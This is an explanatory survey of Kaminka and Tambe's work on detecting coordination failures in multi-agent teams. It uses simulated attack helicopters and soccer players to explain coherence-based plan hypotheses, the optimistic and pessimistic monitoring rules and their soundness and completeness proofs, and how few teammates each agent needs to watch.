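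The helicopters must agree that they are engaging the enemy but must avoid firing together, so the designer has to specify which rule applies at each level of the tree. Formation flying needs a different kind of check because each helicopter's speed depends on the leader's. Coordination there fails when a helicopter drifts outside an allowed range, even if all the pilots are on the same plan.

The rules differ greatly in how much they forbid. Kaminka notes that if each of *N* agents can be in any of *k* states, there are *k^N* combinations, and all the agents agree in only *k* of them. For three pilots and four team plans, that makes 4 acceptable combinations out of 64. If each of the three pilots is instead hiding, rising or firing, and at most one may fire, 20 of the 27 combinations are acceptable. A randomly chosen pilot that misbehaved would nearly always break the rule of agreement,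 but could easily go unnoticed under the firing rule.

The later *Towards Model-Based Diagnosis of Coordination Failures* puts both kinds of rule into one graph, whose links connect actions that must happen together or must not. *Diagnosis of coordination failures* replaces these pairwise links with matrices, because the earlier methods were useful only for small groups. Pairwise links also cannot express some rules, such as that at least one of three pilots must keep watch, because any two may look away as long as the third does not.

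### The helicopter that stayed at base

In another failure that Kaminka and Tambe collected, three helicopters were to take off and head out on a mission. One pilot failed to process its orders correctly and hovered over the base indefinitely. The other two left but could not carry out the mission without it.

All three pilots had selected the same team plan, so comparing team plans revealed no difference. Their individual plans did differ, because each pilot chooses its own method of flight, which sets its height and speed. The hovering pilot compared its method with that of a teammate in the same role, subordinate in the formation, and flagged a possible failure because the two methods differed.

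The pilot then had to decide whether the difference mattered. The choice of flight method depended on the mission orders, and headquarters was very unlikely to have deliberately sent different orders to two members of one team. The pilot therefore contacted its teammates and commander to resolve the problem. The comparison had raised its suspicion, but it also needed to know how military orders work to judge that the suspicion justified contacting them.

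Many differences between individual plans are harmless. Two helicopters cannot occupy the same place, so their actions will always differ in some ways. Kaminka and Tambe acknowledge that their measures of similarity depend on the application and are hard to reuse, and that the failures these measures flag are not all real or equally important. Comparing pilots who share a role also does little to help the scout, since no other pilot has its role.

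### A partner that has left

A difference in plans is weaker evidence of a failure when the other agent is not a teammate. Huber and Durfee, whose work Kaminka and Tambe discuss, studied agents that have no joint goals and cooperate only when it suits their own goals. If one of these agents suddenly heads elsewhere, it may have found something better to do. Its partner may benefit from knowing about the difference but cannot conclude that anything has gone wrong, and the two have no team plan to restore.

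In a team with a joint commitment, a member that leaves without telling the others has failed them. A car leaving a convoy looks the same from behind as one turning off in ordinary traffic, so the watcher has to know beforehand whether the cars have a joint commitment.

### One monitor and fourteen failures

Kaminka and Tambe (1998) tested the comparison on the missed way-point, running every combination of pilots missing it. They gave the monitor to only one pilot, an attacker in one series of runs and the scout in the other, so that pilot had to detect its teammates' failures as well as its own. The monitor added about 60 rules to the pilot's existing 1,200 or so.

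At least one pilot missed the way-point in 14 of the 16 runs. The monitor detected a failure in 11 of them. In 9 of those 11, it also explained the failure by inferring which beliefs it and its teammates did not share, and the team recovered each time. In the table, attacker A carried the monitor in the first series.

| Who missed the way-point | Attacker A monitors | Scout monitors |
|---|---|---|
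| Attacker A | explained | explained |
| Attacker B | explained | explained |
| Scout | explained | explained |
| Both attackers | not detected | explained |
| Attacker A and scout | explained | detected only |
| Attacker B and scout | explained | detected only |
| All three | not detected | not detected |

One of the three misses was due to ambiguity. Both attackers had missed the way-point, so only the scout was on the right plan, W. Because the scout flies ahead under both F and W, attacker A, which was still on F, assumed the scout was on F too. The scout was a better monitor here because attackers fly under F but land under W. When it saw both attackers still in the air, it could tell that neither had switched to W.

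Ambiguity is also why the scout could detect two failures but not explain them. In both, the scout itself had missed the way-point and saw the attackers split. This is the case described earlier, in which RESCteam could not select a plan for the whole team.

In one of the recorded successes, attacker A detected the scout's failure when both attackers had landed. Kaminka and Tambe don't explain how, and a scout that has missed the way-point also flies ahead. In their 2000 tests, which used RESL instead of RESCteam, an attacker missed this same failure. In their 1998 text, they also state that one of the six failures in which the monitoring pilot had itself seen the way-point went unexplained, but their tables mark all six as explained. The count of nine may therefore be one too high.

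Together, the two series suggest that monitoring by an attacker and the scout would be enough to detect and explain every failure in which at least one pilot was right, since each of those rows in the table has at least one "explained". Kaminka and Tambe count 12 such cases, six combinations run once in each series. Their conclusion combines results from runs with one monitor each, so it assumes that two monitors working at the same time would not interfere with each other.

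The figure of 11 out of 14 gives every combination of failures the same weight, so it doesn't estimate how often the monitor would succeed in ordinary use. If sensors fail rarely and independently, most failures will involve only one pilot, and according to the tables the monitor explained all six of those. But every run varies a single scenario, in which landing makes the change of plan easy to see. The tables give no result for the two runs without a failure, so the experiment provides no false alarm rate.

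### What the alternatives would have caught

According to Kaminka and Tambe, self-monitoring would have detected none of the 14 failures, even if all three pilots had used it. They argue this from how self-monitoring works and did not run it for comparison. A self-monitoring pilot checks its own sensors for the way-point, and the pilots that missed the way-point had no reading to check. The pilots that saw it had behaved correctly, so they had no errors of their own to find.

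Imitation would have helped in the two runs where one attacker missed the way-point and the other did not, because the first would have copied the second and landed correctly. But in two other runs, an attacker that was right at first would have copied the other's mistake. The scout has nobody to copy, and if it imitated the attackers, it would land beside them while they waited for it to go ahead.

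An attacker that correctly lands by imitating its teammate is still on plan F, so its next actions will come from F and may not fit what the team is doing. The comparison lets its pilot infer that the teammates have switched to W and decide whether to switch too. Kaminka and Tambe describe imitation as a special case of their method, in which an agent always adopts the other's view.

### Mistakes that the whole team shares

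In the remaining two misses, all three pilots overlooked the way-point and flew on together, so there was no difference between their plans to detect. In 1997, Kaminka and Tambe had guessed that identical, simultaneous failures would be very rare in complex settings, but they did not test this.

The guess depends on whether the failures are independent. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each pilot independently misses the way-point on 10% of missions. All three will then miss it on 0.1% of missions. If fog also hides the way-point from everyone on 1% of missions, all three will miss it on about 1.1%, eleven times as often. Pilots that run the same program are particularly likely to fail together, since they may share a faulty rule as well as being affected by the same weather.

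Agreement is still some evidence of being right. *How wise is the crowd* uses mathematical models and simulations to show that people can reasonably infer accuracy from agreement under a wide range of conditions. But informants who rely on the same faulty source may agree because of the fault. For example, three pilots who all missed the way-point in the same fog provide little more evidence than one.

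In their 2000 article, Kaminka and Tambe no longer count a shared mistake as a coordination failure, because the pilots still agree on the plan. Under that definition, the 1998 monitor detected 11 of 12 failures. The change clarifies what the method is meant to detect, but a shared mistake can still harm the mission. The article also describes a scout that never identifies the enemy, perhaps because the enemy is not there. The scout keeps searching, the attackers keep waiting, and all three stay on W indefinitely without disagreeing.

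How much this matters depends on how many failures involve disagreement. Kaminka and Tambe give a preliminary figure of over 30%, but they don't give the total number of reports or say how they classified them. The figure may also be too high for all failures, because the reports came from people watching the runs. Observers quickly notice one helicopter landing while another flies on, but they may miss three flying past a way-point in formation.

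To catch a shared mistake, the team needs a check on its progress that does not depend on its members' agreement. The designer's own checks can provide this when the sensors work, but comparing teammates also depends on those checks. A reviewer of the 1998 paper suggested testing the monitor with them switched off. Kaminka and Tambe replied that no pilot would then detect the way-point, so the monitor would have nothing to compare. They also cite Parker's formation-keeping experiments, in which the most fault-tolerant strategy was for the agents to monitor both each other and their progress towards the goal.

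## Missed failures and false alarms when behaviour is ambiguous

Comparing two plan trees is easy once the watcher knows which plan its teammate is following, but usually it has only a list of plans that fit the teammate's behaviour. For example, when all three pilots have just detected the way-point and are following W, attacker A has four combinations of plans to consider, because the scout is flying and could also be following F, while attacker B has landed and could also be following H.

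A team hypothesis assigns each member one plan that fits what that member is doing. In the order scout, attacker A, attacker B, the four hypotheses here are (W,W,W), (W,W,H), (F,W,W) and (F,W,H). In (W,W,W) all three pilots are following the same team plan, and in the others at least one is following a different plan. All four fit the same movements, so attacker A cannot tell by looking whether anything is wrong.

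### Ranking hypotheses by agreement

Kaminka and Tambe rank team hypotheses by their coherence:

$$\text{coherence} = \frac{\text{number of agents}}{\text{number of different plans}}$$

| Hypothesis (scout, A, B) | Different plans | Coherence | Failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (W,W,W) | 1 | 3 | no |
| (W,W,H) | 2 | 3/2 | yes |
| (F,W,W) | 2 | 3/2 | yes |
| (F,W,H) | 3 | 1 | yes |

Attacker A bases its decision on the most coherent hypothesis and picks at random if several tie. It does this because teammates are trying to agree, so agreements should outnumber disagreements. Here it picks (W,W,W) and correctly reports nothing. Programs that diagnose faulty equipment often similarly prefer the explanation with the fewest faults.

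Sometimes every hypothesis contains a failure. In Kaminka and Bowling's example, the attacker that missed the scout's radio call is still on W. It sees that the scout has landed, which fits J and H, and that the other attacker is flying, which fits J and F. Three of the four combinations have a coherence of 1. The true one, with both teammates on J, has a coherence of 3/2. The attacker could have picked any of the four and still known that the team had split.

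Coherence depends on the number of different plans and ignores how many agents follow each. If six pilots follow two plans, the coherence is 3 whether they split five against one or three against three. In *I'm OK, You're OK, We're OK*, Kaminka and Tambe ranked hypotheses by the number of agents in agreement, which would favour five against one. Both measures rank full agreement highest, and every other hypothesis contains a failure, so the choice of measure doesn't affect whether the watcher reports one.

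### The way-point as one attacker sees it

Kaminka and Tambe went through every combination of pilots missing the way-point, with attacker A watching, and compared two rules. Under the optimistic rule, the watcher picks the most coherent hypothesis, and under the pessimistic rule, the least coherent one. The triples are again in the order scout, A, B.

| Case | Who missed the way-point | Actual plans | Most coherent hypothesis | Least coherent hypothesis |
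|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | nobody | (W,W,W) | (W,W,W): no failure, correct | (F,W,H): **false alarm** |
| 2 | A | (W,F,W) | (F,F,W): detected | (W,F,H): detected |
| 3 | B | (W,W,F) | (W,W,F): detected | (F,W,F): detected |
| 4 | A and B | (W,F,F) | (F,F,F): **missed** | (W,F,F): detected |
| 5 | scout | (F,W,W) | (W,W,W): **missed** | (F,W,H): detected |
| 6 | A and scout | (F,F,W) | (F,F,W): detected | (W,F,H): detected |
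| 7 | B and scout | (F,W,F) | (F,W,F): detected | (F,W,F): detected |
| 8 | all three | (F,F,F) | (F,F,F): no failure, correct | (W,F,F): **false alarm** |

(Cases 1 and 8 count as healthy because the pilots agree, even though in case 8 they have all flown past the way-point. The table leaves out J, which a flying attacker's behaviour would also fit, but adding it would change none of the verdicts.)

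With the optimistic rule, attacker A detects four of the six failures and never raises a false alarm. It misses case 4, where both attackers flew on, and case 5, where only the scout did. With the pessimistic rule, it detects all six failures but also reports a failure in both healthy cases. Raising an alarm in all eight cases without monitoring anyone would give the same result.

The errors fall where they do because the eight cases look like only four to attacker A:

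| What attacker A knows | Cases that look like this | Has the team split? |
|---|---|---|
| A is on W, B is on the ground | 1 and 5 | in case 5 only |
| A is on F, B is flying | 4 and 8 | in case 4 only |
| A is on F, B is on the ground | 2 and 6 | in both |
| A is on W, B is flying | 3 and 7 | in both |

The two cases in each row differ only in whether the scout is on F or W, and the scout flies ahead either way. When the attackers disagree with each other, this does not matter, because the team has split whatever the scout is doing. When they agree, everything depends on the scout's plan, and attacker A can only guess. Under the optimistic rule it guesses that the scout agrees, and under the pessimistic rule it guesses that the scout does not. (The scout can detect both of the failures that attacker A misses, which is a reason to have more than one watcher.)

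### Why each rule guarantees only half

Detection is sound if every reported failure is real, and complete if every real failure is reported. Kaminka and Tambe proved that the optimistic rule is always sound. Suppose everyone is on the same plan, P. P fits everyone's behaviour, so "everyone is on P" is one of the watcher's hypotheses, and no hypothesis can be more coherent. The watcher picks either this one or another that is just as coherent, which must also put everyone on a single plan. In both cases it finds no disagreement and reports nothing, so any failure it does report is real.

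To prove that the pessimistic rule is complete, suppose two members are on different plans. The true combination of plans is one of the watcher's hypotheses, and it contains at least two plans. The least coherent hypothesis, which the rule selects, contains at least as many, so the watcher always finds a disagreement.

The two rules can also be written without ranking anything. Let $H_i$ be the set of plans that fit member $i$'s behaviour. A watcher using the optimistic rule reports a failure when no single plan fits everyone:

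$$H_1 \cap H_2 \cap \dots \cap H_n = \varnothing$$

A watcher using the pessimistic rule reports a failure when more than one plan fits anyone at all:

$$|H_1 \cup H_2 \cup \dots \cup H_n| > 1$$

In case 5, the sets are {F,W} for the scout, {W} for attacker A and {W,H} for attacker B. All three contain W, so the optimistic watcher reports nothing. Together they contain F, W and H, so the pessimistic watcher reports a failure.

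Writing the optimistic rule this way also means it takes little computation. The number of team hypotheses grows exponentially with the size of the team, but the number in which everyone agrees cannot exceed the number of plans. Kaminka and Bowling's algorithm, YOYO, stores only these hypotheses, using one plan tree for the whole team, and reports a disagreement when the observations no longer fit the tree. Its running time grows in proportion to the number of agents, and Kaminka and Bowling tested it on teams of thousands.

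Kaminka and Tambe proved that no fixed rule for choosing a hypothesis by coherence alone can be both sound and complete. Suppose a teammate behaves identically under plans P and Q, and the watcher is on P. The watcher's hypotheses are then (P,P) and (P,Q), whichever of the two plans the teammate is on. The watcher must pick (P,P) to avoid a false alarm if the teammate is on P, and (P,Q) to avoid missing a failure if the teammate is on Q. A fixed rule picks the same hypothesis in both situations, so it gets one of them wrong. Cases 1 and 5 are an example, with W as P and F as Q.

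The proof rules out coherence and every other fixed method that considers only which plans fit the current behaviour, however the method ranks them. Choosing at random doesn't help either, because the watcher would choose each plan with the same probability in both situations. To do better, the watcher needs further information, such as a reply from the teammate or a reason to think one plan more likely than the other. If no two plans looked alike, each set would contain a single plan, and the two rules would always agree.

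### Checking only when the two rules disagree

Kaminka and Tambe compromise by keeping both the most and the least coherent hypothesis. If the most coherent one contains a failure, there is certainly a failure, because the optimistic rule is sound. If the least coherent one contains no failure, there is certainly none, because the pessimistic rule is complete. If only the least coherent one contains a failure, the watcher cannot tell whether there is one and has to check, for example by radio.

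This lets attacker A report a failure in cases 2, 3, 6 and 7 without asking anyone, but it has to check in cases 1, 4, 5 and 8. A watcher using only the pessimistic rule would have to check all eight, so keeping both hypotheses halves the number of checks. If the checks are reliable, the watcher has no false alarms or missed failures.

The saving of half comes from counting each case once, but some cases are more common than others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each pilot independently misses the way-point on 10% of missions. Attacker A then has to check on the 82% of missions where the two attackers agree, either because both saw the way-point (81%) or because both missed it (1%). Only about one check in nine would find a failure. The method saves less as pilots miss the way-point less often. If each pilot missed it on just 1% of missions, attacker A would have to check on 98% of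 them.

Attacker A can never be certain that the team is coordinated, because a flying scout always fits two plans. The same problem arises on the flight to the way-point. With everyone in the air and attacker A on F, the sets of plans are the same as in case 8, so the pessimistic watcher would report a failure throughout the flight. Under the two-hypothesis method, attacker A would have to keep checking, although the pilots are trying to stay off the radio. A designer would therefore need to limit when the watcher checks, for example to once after each expected change of plan.

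### Right about the failure, wrong about the plan

A watcher can detect a failure even when it is wrong about its teammate's new plan. In Kaminka and Tambe's second series of cases, the scout calls the attackers forward and the message may not arrive. In one case, neither attacker hears the call. The scout has switched to J and sees both attackers still on the ground, which fits both W and H. It therefore has two equally coherent hypotheses, (J,W,W) and (J,H,H). In the test, the scout chose between them at random and wrongly picked (J,H,H), but it still correctly reported a failure because neither W nor H is J.

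The mistake matters when the team tries to repair the failure. If the attackers are on W, the scout should repeat its call. If they are on H, they received an order to halt that the scout missed, and the scout should halt too. In these tests, whenever the watcher picked the wrong hypothesis, it also got the cause wrong.

Case 2 of the way-point series has a similar problem. Attacker A has missed the way-point and sees attacker B on the ground. Three hypotheses tie at 3/2, and in the test attacker A picked (F,F,W), in which it and the scout are on F and only attacker B is on W. In reality the scout and attacker B were both on W. If attacker A had then sided with the apparent majority, it would have tried to correct attacker B, the only attacker that was right.

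### What the guarantees take for granted

Both proofs assume that each member's true plan is always among the watcher's hypotheses. Kaminka and Tambe say that this generally holds for RESL in the helicopter and soccer simulations. When the assumption fails, the optimistic rule is no longer sound. For example, if the library has no emergency landings, a pilot on F that sees a teammate land with engine trouble will report a false split. A slow change of plan could have the same effect. An attacker that has just adopted W but has not started to descend still looks like one on F, so a teammate that is already landing would wrongly see a disagreement.

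A gap in the library can also hide a failure. If the library left out H, a pilot on W could explain a landed teammate only by W, and even the pessimistic rule would find no disagreement between them.

This assumption also rules out trackers that commit early to one interpretation, as RESC does. Suppose attacker A is executing plan W and uses RESC to track a landed teammate that is also executing W. If RESC settles on plan H for the teammate, A will report a failure that hasn't happened. RESL avoids this by keeping every plan that fits the observed behaviour.

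The proofs also assume that all team members must share every team plan, but the soccer team's members don't have to while play is on. Kaminka and Tambe's algorithm handles such teams by ignoring a difference between two agents' plans if the agents belong to different sub-teams at that level of the plan tree.

When teammates must avoid doing the same thing, the guarantees are reversed. Matching plans are now the failure, so a watcher that picks the most coherent hypothesis misses no failures, and one that picks the least coherent hypothesis raises no false alarms. However, Kaminka and Tambe's proof covers only groups in which every agent must be on a different plan. The helicopters' rule is looser, because two may hide at once as long as no two fire. Suppose one pilot is hiding, another is firing, and the watcher cannot tell whether the third is hiding or firing. Both hypotheses contain two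 different plans, so they tie, and the watcher may pick the one in which two pilots are firing and raise a false alarm.

In *Detecting Coordination Failures by Observing Groups*, Lindner, Kalech and Kaminka handle such rules by dropping coherence. The designer specifies which combinations of states are allowed, and the watcher reports a failure only if no allowed combination fits the observations. In the firing example, the watcher would report nothing, because the hypothesis with two pilots hiding and one firing is allowed.

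Listing the allowed combinations one by one soon becomes impractical. In their example, a shop has six staff, each in one of eight states, such as selling, guarding or taking a break, which gives 262,144 combinations. The designer instead fills in a grid with a row for each person and a column for each state. One grid covers the times when the guard is on a break or talking to the manager. The storekeeper must then stand guard, the two sellers may each do any of four things, and so on. This grid's 48 cells cover 128 allowed combinations.

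The watcher fills in a second grid with the states that fit what it sees each person doing, and keeps only the marks that appear in both grids. If this leaves a row empty, the staff cannot be following that arrangement. The watcher uses a separate grid for each of the other arrangements, and reports a failure only if the observations fit none of them.

Lindner and colleagues call this an optimistic policy, and it has the same weakness as the optimistic rule. In case 5, attacker A would still miss the scout's failure, because (W,W,W) is allowed and fits what the attacker sees.

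### What probabilities would add

Coherence, like RESL, gives a rare plan such as H the same weight as a common one such as W. It also cannot distinguish two hypotheses in which everyone agrees, such as "we are all still flying" and "we have all started to land".

Kaminka, Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *Monitoring Teams by Overhearing*, used probabilities to separate hypotheses of this last kind. Their program, OVERSEER, followed a team of 11 to 20 agents that was evacuating civilians in a simulation. It could not see the agents and only overheard their messages, about a hundred per run, so it often had to guess whether the team had silently moved on to its next plan. It estimated this from how long each plan usually takes. If a plan lasts $m$ minutes on average, the probability that it has ended within $t$ minutes is

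$$1 - e^{-t/m}$$

For a plan that lasts ten minutes on average, this gives 39% after five minutes and 86% after twenty.

When OVERSEER used these estimates to follow each agent separately, it identified the team's state correctly less than 4% of the time. Assuming that teammates agree, and breaking ties at random, raised accuracy by 15–30%. Adding back the duration estimates, along with predictions of when the team would send a message, raised average accuracy to 84%. The probabilities became useful once the assumption of agreement had ruled out most of the hypotheses.

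The figures measure how well OVERSEER followed a team that was mostly working, and they don't show how well it would detect a split. OVERSEER considered only hypotheses in which the members of each sub-team agreed. Kaminka and colleagues also learned the message predictions from successful runs. These predictions did worse than the duration estimates in two of the ten runs, where more agents crashed or failed to respond, but better in nearly all the others.

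A watcher looking for failures would have to give disagreement a probability too. Suppose again that each pilot independently misses the way-point on 10% of missions. If attacker A is on W and sees attacker B on the ground, A is in case 1 or case 5, and the probability that the scout has missed the way-point is 10%. Watching the scout doesn't change this probability, because the scout flies the same way under both plans. The optimistic watcher ignores the possibility of a miss, while the pessimistic watcher treats a miss as certain.

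If attacker A is on F and sees attacker B flying, agreement can be the less likely explanation. If the team has already passed the way-point, both attackers have missed it. The scout is still nine times as likely to have seen it as to have missed it, so it probably doesn't agree with them. But attacker A doesn't know that the team has passed the way-point, and a healthy team looks exactly the same before reaching it. To use these odds, attacker A would have to combine them with an estimate of how long the flight should take.

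How many failures the optimistic watcher misses therefore depends on whether agreement is normal, but its alarms are sound either way. If all three pilots are equally likely to miss the way-point, and do so independently, attacker A fails to detect exactly a third of the team's splits, however reliable the pilots are. These undetected splits occur in 9% of missions if each pilot misses the way-point 10% of the time, and in about 1% if each misses it 1% of the time. If the two attackers tended to miss the way-point together, for instance because they had the same faulty sensor, attacker A would fail to detect a larger share of the splits.

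With probabilities, attacker A could check on the scout only when the chance of a split passed some threshold, set according to how much harm a false alarm and a missed failure would each do. But its alarms would no longer be guaranteed to be real, and it would depend on figures that the designer may have to guess.

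## Who needs to watch whom

A second watcher can catch failures that attacker A misses, but each extra watcher uses time and computation for monitoring, so the team has to decide who should watch whom.

Kaminka and Tambe call the question of how much an agent should monitor, and which teammates, the monitoring selectivity problem. Earlier theories of teamwork raised this question but didn't answer it. Grosz and Kraus acknowledged that agents cannot detect every conflict between their intentions in practice, and suggested working out a method for each kind of problem separately. Nicholas Jennings, who studied programs that cooperate in industrial settings, proposed rules for what agents should tell each other, including a reduced set for slow connections, but gave no guarantee about what a team using the reduced set would still notice.

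Watching everyone all the time soon becomes impossible as a team grows. If each of *n* agents watches all the others, the team has *n*(*n* − 1) links, where a link is one agent watching another. That makes 6 links for three pilots, 110 for a soccer team and 999,000 for a thousand agents. Each link takes computation, because the watcher has to work out which plans fit what it sees. Some teammates will also be out of sight. Kaminka and Bowling found that a player in simulated soccer could see, on average, at most two or three teammates at a time.

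### What the scout catches and what it misses

With the optimistic rule, attacker A misses case 4, where both attackers have flown past the way-point, and case 5, where only the scout has. The scout catches both because it sees the attackers flying in case 4, when it is on W and they should have landed, and sees them on the ground in case 5, when it is on F and they should be flying. In Kaminka and Tambe's test, the scout detected all six failures in the series and raised no false alarms.

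The scout alone cannot detect every failure. It did well earlier because the only plans in use were F and W, which the attackers carry out differently. Suppose instead that the attackers are waiting on the ground under W when headquarters orders a halt, and the scout misses the order. The attackers switch to H and stay where they are. The scout sees them on the ground, as W requires, and flies on towards the enemy. The attackers can detect the failure because they can see the scout flying, and under H it should have landed.

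A team member using the optimistic rule only has to check whether each teammate's behaviour fits the watcher's own plan. The watcher knows which plan it is following, so the only hypothesis without a disagreement is that everyone is following that plan. If a teammate's behaviour rules that plan out, the watcher reports a failure. Otherwise it reports nothing.

### Key agents and the six pairs of plans

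A key agent for two plans is a member whose behaviour under one of them cannot be mistaken for its behaviour under the other. Let $M(B/P)$ be the set of plans that fit what agent $B$ does while it is following plan $P$. Then $B$ is a key agent for $P$ and $Q$ if the two sets have nothing in common:

$$M(B/P) \cap M(B/Q) = \varnothing$$

A key agent's actions may not reveal exactly which plan it is following. The scout is a key agent for W and H, because it flies under W and lands under H. A watcher that sees it flying can rule out H but not F.

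Kaminka and Tambe call a set of team plans observably partitioned if every pair of plans in it has at least one key agent. The helicopters' four plans make six pairs:

| Pair of plans | Scout | Attackers | Key agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| F and W | flies under both | fly under F, land under W | attackers |
| F and H | flies under F, lands under H | fly under F, land under H | scout and attackers |
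| F and J | flies under F, stops under J | fly under both | scout |
| W and H | flies under W, lands under H | on the ground under both | scout |
| W and J | flies under W, stops under J | on the ground under W, fly under J | scout and attackers |
| H and J | stops under both | on the ground under H, fly under J | attackers |

(For F and H, Kaminka and Tambe's own table lists only the attackers, but by their description the scout also behaves differently under the two plans.)

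Every pair has a key agent, so the set is observably partitioned. All three pilots are key agents for some pair, but the two attackers always behave alike, so watching both adds nothing to what one of them reveals. The scout and one attacker are enough to identify a plan that they share:

| | Attacker flies | Attacker is on the ground |
|---|---|---|
| **Scout flies** | F | W |
| **Scout has stopped** | J | H |

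Watching one helicopter would not be enough, because an observer can see only whether it is flying, and there are four plans to tell apart.

Suppose the scout and attacker A watch each other, and attacker B watches both. This takes four links instead of six. If neither the scout nor attacker A sees anything wrong, each one's behaviour fits the other's plan. Their plans must then be in the same row and the same column of the grid, so they are the same plan. If attacker B sees nothing wrong either, its plan must also be in that row and column, so all three pilots have the same plan. Three pilots can be spread over four plans in 64 ways, 60 of which are splits, and in all 60 at least one pilot notices.

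The drawback of using fewer links is that nobody watches attacker B. If B alone misses the way-point and flies on, only B can discover the failure, by seeing that attacker A has landed. If the fault that kept B from seeing the way-point also keeps it from seeing its teammates, nobody notices the failure. With all six links, the scout and attacker A would both see B still flying.

### Why the team as a whole misses nothing

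Kaminka and Tambe's main result generalises this example to teams in which all members share every team plan and the plans are observably partitioned. If every member watches the key agents with the optimistic rule, and its hypotheses about each one always include that agent's true plan, the team detects every failure and raises no false alarms.

The team raises no false alarms because the optimistic rule is sound for each member.

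To see that the team misses nothing, suppose that one member is on plan P and another is on plan Q. Some key agent K tells these two plans apart, and everyone is watching it. K may itself be one of the two members. There are three possibilities:

1. K is on P. Its behaviour does not fit Q, so the member on Q notices.
2. K is on Q. Its behaviour does not fit P, so the member on P notices.
3. K is on some other plan, R. Its behaviour cannot fit both P and Q, so the member on P or the member on Q notices, and perhaps both do.

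The helicopters illustrate the last possibility. Suppose the scout has found the enemy, radioed the attackers and stopped under J. Attacker A missed the call and is still waiting under W, while attacker B has been ordered to halt and is under H. Both attackers are on the ground, so neither notices a problem by watching the other. The scout is the only key agent for W and H, and it is under neither. Its stopping fits H but not W, so attacker A notices the failure.

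A single watcher would miss some failures or raise some false alarms unless it kept checking by radio. When all members watch, each can use the simple rule without radio checks. This guarantees only that at least one member will notice a failure, and that member still has to tell the others or change its own plan.

Kaminka proved that a team member monitoring alone with the optimistic rule can also save effort by watching only the key agents, and loses nothing by doing so. If a teammate is not a key agent for the plans that it and the watcher are following, its behaviour fits the watcher's plan anyway.

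In the 1999 version of the result, Kaminka and Tambe had every team member watch every other. Their 2000 article required members to watch only the key agents. Members who don't know which agents are key can watch everyone, and the guarantee still holds.

### What the proof assumes about ambiguity

The last step of the proof, where K is executing its own plan R, needs an assumption that the 2000 article does not state. Kaminka and Tambe argue that if K looked the same under R and P, and under R and Q, it could not be a key agent for P and Q. This would follow if looking the same were transitive, but it need not be.

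Here is an invented example. Suppose that watchers accept any height above 10 metres as flying, any height below 30 metres as landing, and anything from 10 to 30 metres as hovering. A helicopter at 100 metres fits only flying, and one on the ground fits only landing. A helicopter hovering at 20 metres fits all three. Three pilots have the following plans:

| Plan | Pilot 1 | Pilot 2 | Pilot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
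| P | hovers | flies | flies |
| Q | flies | hovers | lands |
| R | lands | lands | hovers |

Every pair of plans has a key agent: pilot 3 for P and Q, pilot 2 for P and R, and pilot 1 for Q and R. Suppose that pilot 1 is on P, pilot 2 on Q and pilot 3 on R, and all three hover at 20 metres. Pilot 1 expects the other two to be flying, pilot 3 expects the other two to be landing, and pilot 2 expects one of each. At that height a pilot could be either flying or landing, so nobody notices that the three are following different plans.

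Kaminka and Bowling rule this out by explicitly assuming symmetry. If an agent's behaviour under two plans can ever be interpreted the same way, then each plan must be a possible interpretation of its behaviour under the other. The hovering helicopters violate this assumption, because hovering can be mistaken for flying but flying at 100 metres cannot be mistaken for hovering. With symmetry, each agent's plans divide into separate groups whose members look alike, and the last step of the proof is valid.

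Kaminka calls the symmetry assumption strong and gives an example in which dropping it makes detection easier. Suppose that $M(B/P)$ is {P, R} and $M(B/Q)$ is {Q, R}. The sets overlap, so B is not a key agent for P and Q. But a watcher following P would still notice B following Q, because P does not fit what B is doing. Without symmetry, the definition of a key agent can therefore leave out members who would reveal a failure and include members who might not.

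The helicopters satisfy the assumption as long as nobody confuses flying with stopping. Plan J is the doubtful one, because the scout may hover at low altitude under it. If a watcher could mistake this for low-level flight, F and J would have no key agent, because the attackers fly under both. In a small team, the designer can check every combination of plans (64 for the helicopters) instead of relying on symmetry.

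### Two agents who each look right to the other

When a pair of plans has no key agent, two agents are enough to produce a failure that nobody detects. Suppose that the scout has flown out of sight and the two attackers are on the ground. Attacker A is waiting under W. Attacker B has received an order to halt, which A missed, and is on H. A thinks that B is waiting too, and B thinks that A has also halted. In the notation above, agents $A_1$ on $P_1$ and $A_2$ on $P_2$ both miss the failure when

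$$P_1 \in M(A_2/P_2) \quad \text{and} \quad P_2 \in M(A_1/P_1)$$

The disagreement becomes visible only when the scout calls. Attacker A then takes off under J, and if B is still obeying the order to halt, A sees that B has stayed on the ground. By then the scout is waiting near the enemy for two helicopters, but only one is coming.

Designers can look for such situations before the mission by checking each pair of plans. Kaminka and Tambe propose marking these situations as risky points where agents must send a message, even if no one suspects a failure. An agent can also check during the mission by working out which plans a teammate would infer from the agent's own behaviour. If these include a plan that the teammate might be following by mistake, the agent knows that watching will not establish whether coordination has failed.

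The message can be short, and only one agent has to send it. Kaminka and Bowling point out that any agent can become a key agent by announcing its plan. In the example, attacker A could radio that it is waiting, and B, on H, would see the disagreement at once. It would be safest to require the announcement whichever plan the sender is on, so that a listener who hears nothing knows something is wrong. If attackers announced only halts, the listener could not tell a lost message from the absence of a halt.

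Kaminka and Tambe say that observable partitioning is not hard to design, since team members usually have visibly different roles. But their evidence is one team with four plans, which already use all four combinations of two roles that can each be flying or stopped. A fifth team plan would look the same as one of these unless it came with a new visible behaviour, such as circling, or a message. In general, a team with *r* roles that can each show *b* distinguishable behaviours can have at most *bʳ* plans that look different.

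### When the team is too large to see

The result also requires that everyone can see the key agents, which Kaminka and Tambe acknowledge is a strong demand. A soccer player might see one key agent but not another. Kaminka and Bowling therefore relaxed the condition while keeping the same guarantee. For each plan that it might confuse with its own, a member that is not a key agent for the two plans only has to watch one agent that is, and can choose any it can see. However, all the key agents for a pair of plans must watch each other.

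An invented team of 100 agents with two plans illustrates how much this saves. Ten of the agents act in visibly different ways depending on which plan they are carrying out.

| Arrangement | Links |
|---|---|
| Everyone watches everyone | 9,900 |
| Everyone watches all ten key agents | 990 |
| The other 90 each watch one key agent, and the ten watch each other | 180 |
| Everyone else watches the same one key agent | 99 |

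The last arrangement needs the least monitoring, and the proof of the 2000 result allows it because the proof uses only one key agent for each pair of plans. But the other 99 agents must all be able to see the same teammate. No arrangement can work with fewer than 99 links, because the team would then split into at least two groups that don't watch each other, and a disagreement between the groups would go unnoticed.

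Even Kaminka and Bowling's relaxed condition requires a lot of monitoring in a soccer team. Every player behaves differently under the plans for open play and for interruptions, so all eleven are key agents for that pair of plans and would have to watch each other. Kaminka and Bowling reconstructed who could see whom in thousands of game situations and found that players could meet the condition by sight alone in only about 5% of them.

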